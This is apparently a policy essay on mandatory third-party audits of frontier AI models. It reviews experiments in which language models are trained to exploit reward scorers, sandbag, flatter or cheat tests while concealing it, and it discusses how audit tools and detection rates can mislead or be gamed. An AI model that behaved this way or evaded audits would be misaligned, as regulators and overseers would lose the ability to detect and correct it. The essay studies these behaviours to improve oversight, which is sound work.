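Some states have started to make outside audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording. Virginia has told a commission to study how the state could license auditors.

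California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI safety. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits. The working groups could therefore decide which techniques auditors use, with less public debate than a bill would get. If they listed accepted techniques, an auditor who preferred another might worry that using it would hurt her standing.

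More proposals followed in the second half of 2026. A senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Requiring audits does not remove that difficulty, so legislatures need a way to tell good audits from bad ones.

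### Four teams and one planted objective

Researchers can test an audit by hiding a problem in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only query it.

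The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. But only one team had limited access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The three successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so we cannot tell from the score alone how much the interpretability tools contributed. Because all four teams examined the same model, three successes out of four do not mean that such audits find 75% of hidden objectives.

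In another exercise that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. The auditors could not identify these models with black-box access alone.

Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot do the same exercise again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and built many more models for it to investigate.

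### What AuditBench found

Researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters anyone can download, and gave each copy one of 14 problems. Some copies flattered every user or invented citations about AI safety. Others had problems that appeared only in particular situations. For example, some gave researchers from Anthropic purely positive feedback but treated everyone else normally.

The researchers planted each of 14 problems by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

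The agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden problem, and the run succeeded if another AI model judged any of them right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
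|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompts the model to write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often failed to use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it.

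Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and a form of steering based on prompts that had elicited confessions. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Steering means adding a pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The next table shows the average effect of all five white-box tools.

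| How researchers planted the problem | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 percentage points better |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Some tools worked better on particular models than their averages suggest. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which picked up patterns related to AI governance and criticism of government. However, two of the black-box tools raised this to 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers.

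These results come from one base model and a fairly small investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better, and much stronger agents are now available. The benchmark did not include attribution graphs. The results still give legislatures reason for caution, because a law requiring sparse autoencoders would have mandated one of the less useful tools tested.

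### How an honest interpretability result can mislead

The tools misled the agent in these experiments even though nobody had manipulated them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to problems they did not have. The agent then investigated these false confessions instead of continuing a search that might have worked. Even on the easiest group of models, this lowered its success rate by 11 percentage points. A regulator who read such a confession in a transcript might take it as proof of a hidden objective.

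A correct clue can also lead to the wrong conclusion, or to none. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder picked up directly relevant patterns about the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

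Someone also has to decide which evidence the auditor sees. The raw output of a sparse autoencoder was too long and noisy for the agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to discard parts of the text where the patterns had no common theme. This was reasonable, but a different filter would have produced different evidence. A developer preparing a report for a regulator is as free to choose the filter as a bank is to choose the settings for LIME.

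Probes can produce many false alarms when the behaviour they are meant to detect is rare. Suppose 100 answers in a million are deceptive, and a probe flags 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. It will flag 99 deceptive answers and 9,999 honest ones. About 1% of the alarms are real, although the developer could truthfully advertise the probe as 99% accurate.

Developers can also train models in ways that make internal measurements misleading.

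### What carries over from LIME and SHAP

Language models, like credit models, can behave differently when they recognise a known test. To fool LIME, Slack and colleagues had to build a component that recognised its altered records. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look unlike ordinary requests. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and it requires evaluators to use techniques that reduce this risk.

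Researchers can also interpret the same model in more than one way. Suppose a layer's activations are (2, 2). A dictionary that contains the pattern (1, 1) describes them as that pattern at strength 2, while one that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes them as two patterns, each at strength 2. Both descriptions are exact. If a researcher has labelled the single pattern "hostility to AI laws" and the other two "law" and "criticism", the first description sounds alarming and the second does not. To choose between them, she has to test how the model behaves, for example by asking it about AI laws and other laws.

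The specific attack on LIME and SHAP does not carry over to probes and sparse autoencoders. It works because LIME and SHAP run the model on unrealistic records, whereas a probe or sparse autoencoder can read the activations while the model processes ordinary text. The 2020 experiment is therefore not evidence that these tools are as easy to fool. Steering is a partial exception because it puts the model into a state that normal use might never produce. The false confessions resemble the arbitrary scores that a credit model can give to applicants who could not exist.

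A frontier developer also has far more access than a refused loan applicant, who has a letter, or her regulator, who may have a chart. The developer has the model's parameters, its training data and every earlier version. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training. The agent inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. An outside auditor could make this comparison only if the developer gave her both versions.

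A developer may not know that its language model has a hidden objective, whereas a bank that rigs its credit model knows what the model does. The developer has good reason to find out, so its own researchers mostly use interpretability in a cooperative setting. As with a bank's charts, that changes once the results go to a regulator, who has to consider that either the model or the company may be misleading her.

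### Requiring a detection rate

A property-based rule for credit models can require the bank to show that its model does not use an applicant's sex. The equivalent for a frontier model would be to show that the model has no hidden objective, but no existing test can establish that. A law can instead set a requirement for the audit, such as finding planted problems at a stated rate. The auditor may then use probes, red-teaming or any other method that achieves that rate.

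Evaluators can test for dangerous abilities more directly, by trying to get the model to complete a dangerous task. A model that completes the task has the ability. If it doesn't, the evaluators may not have tried hard enough, so the Code requires them to match the effort of the people who might misuse the model.

How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden problem depends on the audit's detection rate. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of a hidden problem before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The first two detection rates below come from AuditBench. The first is the average for all tools on the hardest group of models, and the second is the best tool's overall rate.

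| Share of planted problems the audit finds | Chance of a hidden problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The audit in the first row adds little evidence about whether the model has hidden objectives. If a developer reported only that "an independent audit found no hidden objectives," readers could not tell whether the result belonged in the first row or the last.

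To establish a high rate, auditors need many different planted problems. If an audit finds all $n$ of them, and they are a random sample of the problems that matter, the true rate is at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. For the 14 problems in AuditBench this would be 81%. An audit would have to find 29 out of 29 to support a claim of 90%. Running the same audit 16 times on one model makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't replace other problems.

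A developer could also manipulate the rate by choosing which problems to plant. The best tool in AuditBench found 87% and 83% of the problems in the two groups of models that had learned them from documents. The four groups are equally large and the overall rate was 58%, so the other two must have averaged about 31%. A developer that tested the tool only on models trained on documents could truthfully report a rate above 80%. Employers in New York City can hide bias in the same way, by pooling figures from different jobs.

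The rule also has to count false alarms. In AuditBench the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, which is fine for comparing tools but would be unhelpful in a report to a regulator. Including some models without planted problems would show how often auditors find something that isn't there. Those results would still need careful interpretation, because ordinary models have faults of their own, and reporting a real fault is not a false alarm.

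Such a clause might read as follows, again only as an illustration.

> **Illustration D: detection rate.**
> (1) Before deploying a frontier model, a developer shall have an independent auditor examine the model for hidden objectives and concealed abilities.
> (2) The auditor shall apply the same procedure to copies of the model with planted problems and to copies without them. A body independent of the developer and the auditor shall choose the problems and shall not tell the auditor which copies contain them.
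> (3) The auditor shall report the share of planted problems found for each way of planting them, the number of false alarms, and the techniques used.
> (4) The auditor may use any technique and shall have access to the model's activations, parameters and training data.

This would be possible but would take some effort. Sheshadri and colleagues planted problems by training a small add-on for each model on 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents. A developer would have to allow similar training on copies of its most valuable model, probably on its own premises for security. Its staff would then have to keep the auditor from learning which problems had been planted.

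The most serious objection, which Sheshadri and colleagues raise themselves, is that planted problems may not resemble real ones. They trained each problem into the model explicitly, and such narrow training changes a small part of the model in ways researchers can often read. A problem that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely and harder to find. In that case, an audit that finds 95% of planted problems could find a much smaller, unknown share of real ones.

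Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones, so a high detection rate does not show that a model is safe. A low rate is still a bad sign, because an audit that misses most planted problems is unlikely to do well on harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types of model, because nobody knows which type best matches future frontier models. A regulator could also ask developers to keep old versions of models in which users later discovered a serious fault. Auditors who had not heard of the fault could then try to find it, which would test the procedure on problems that nobody planted.

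Developers could adopt detection rates without a new law. The Code already lists model organisms among its examples and requires evidence that results apply outside the test. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that wrote a minimum detection rate into its framework would be legally required to meet it. Neither law requires developers to make that commitment, and a developer that makes it takes on a risk its competitors can avoid.
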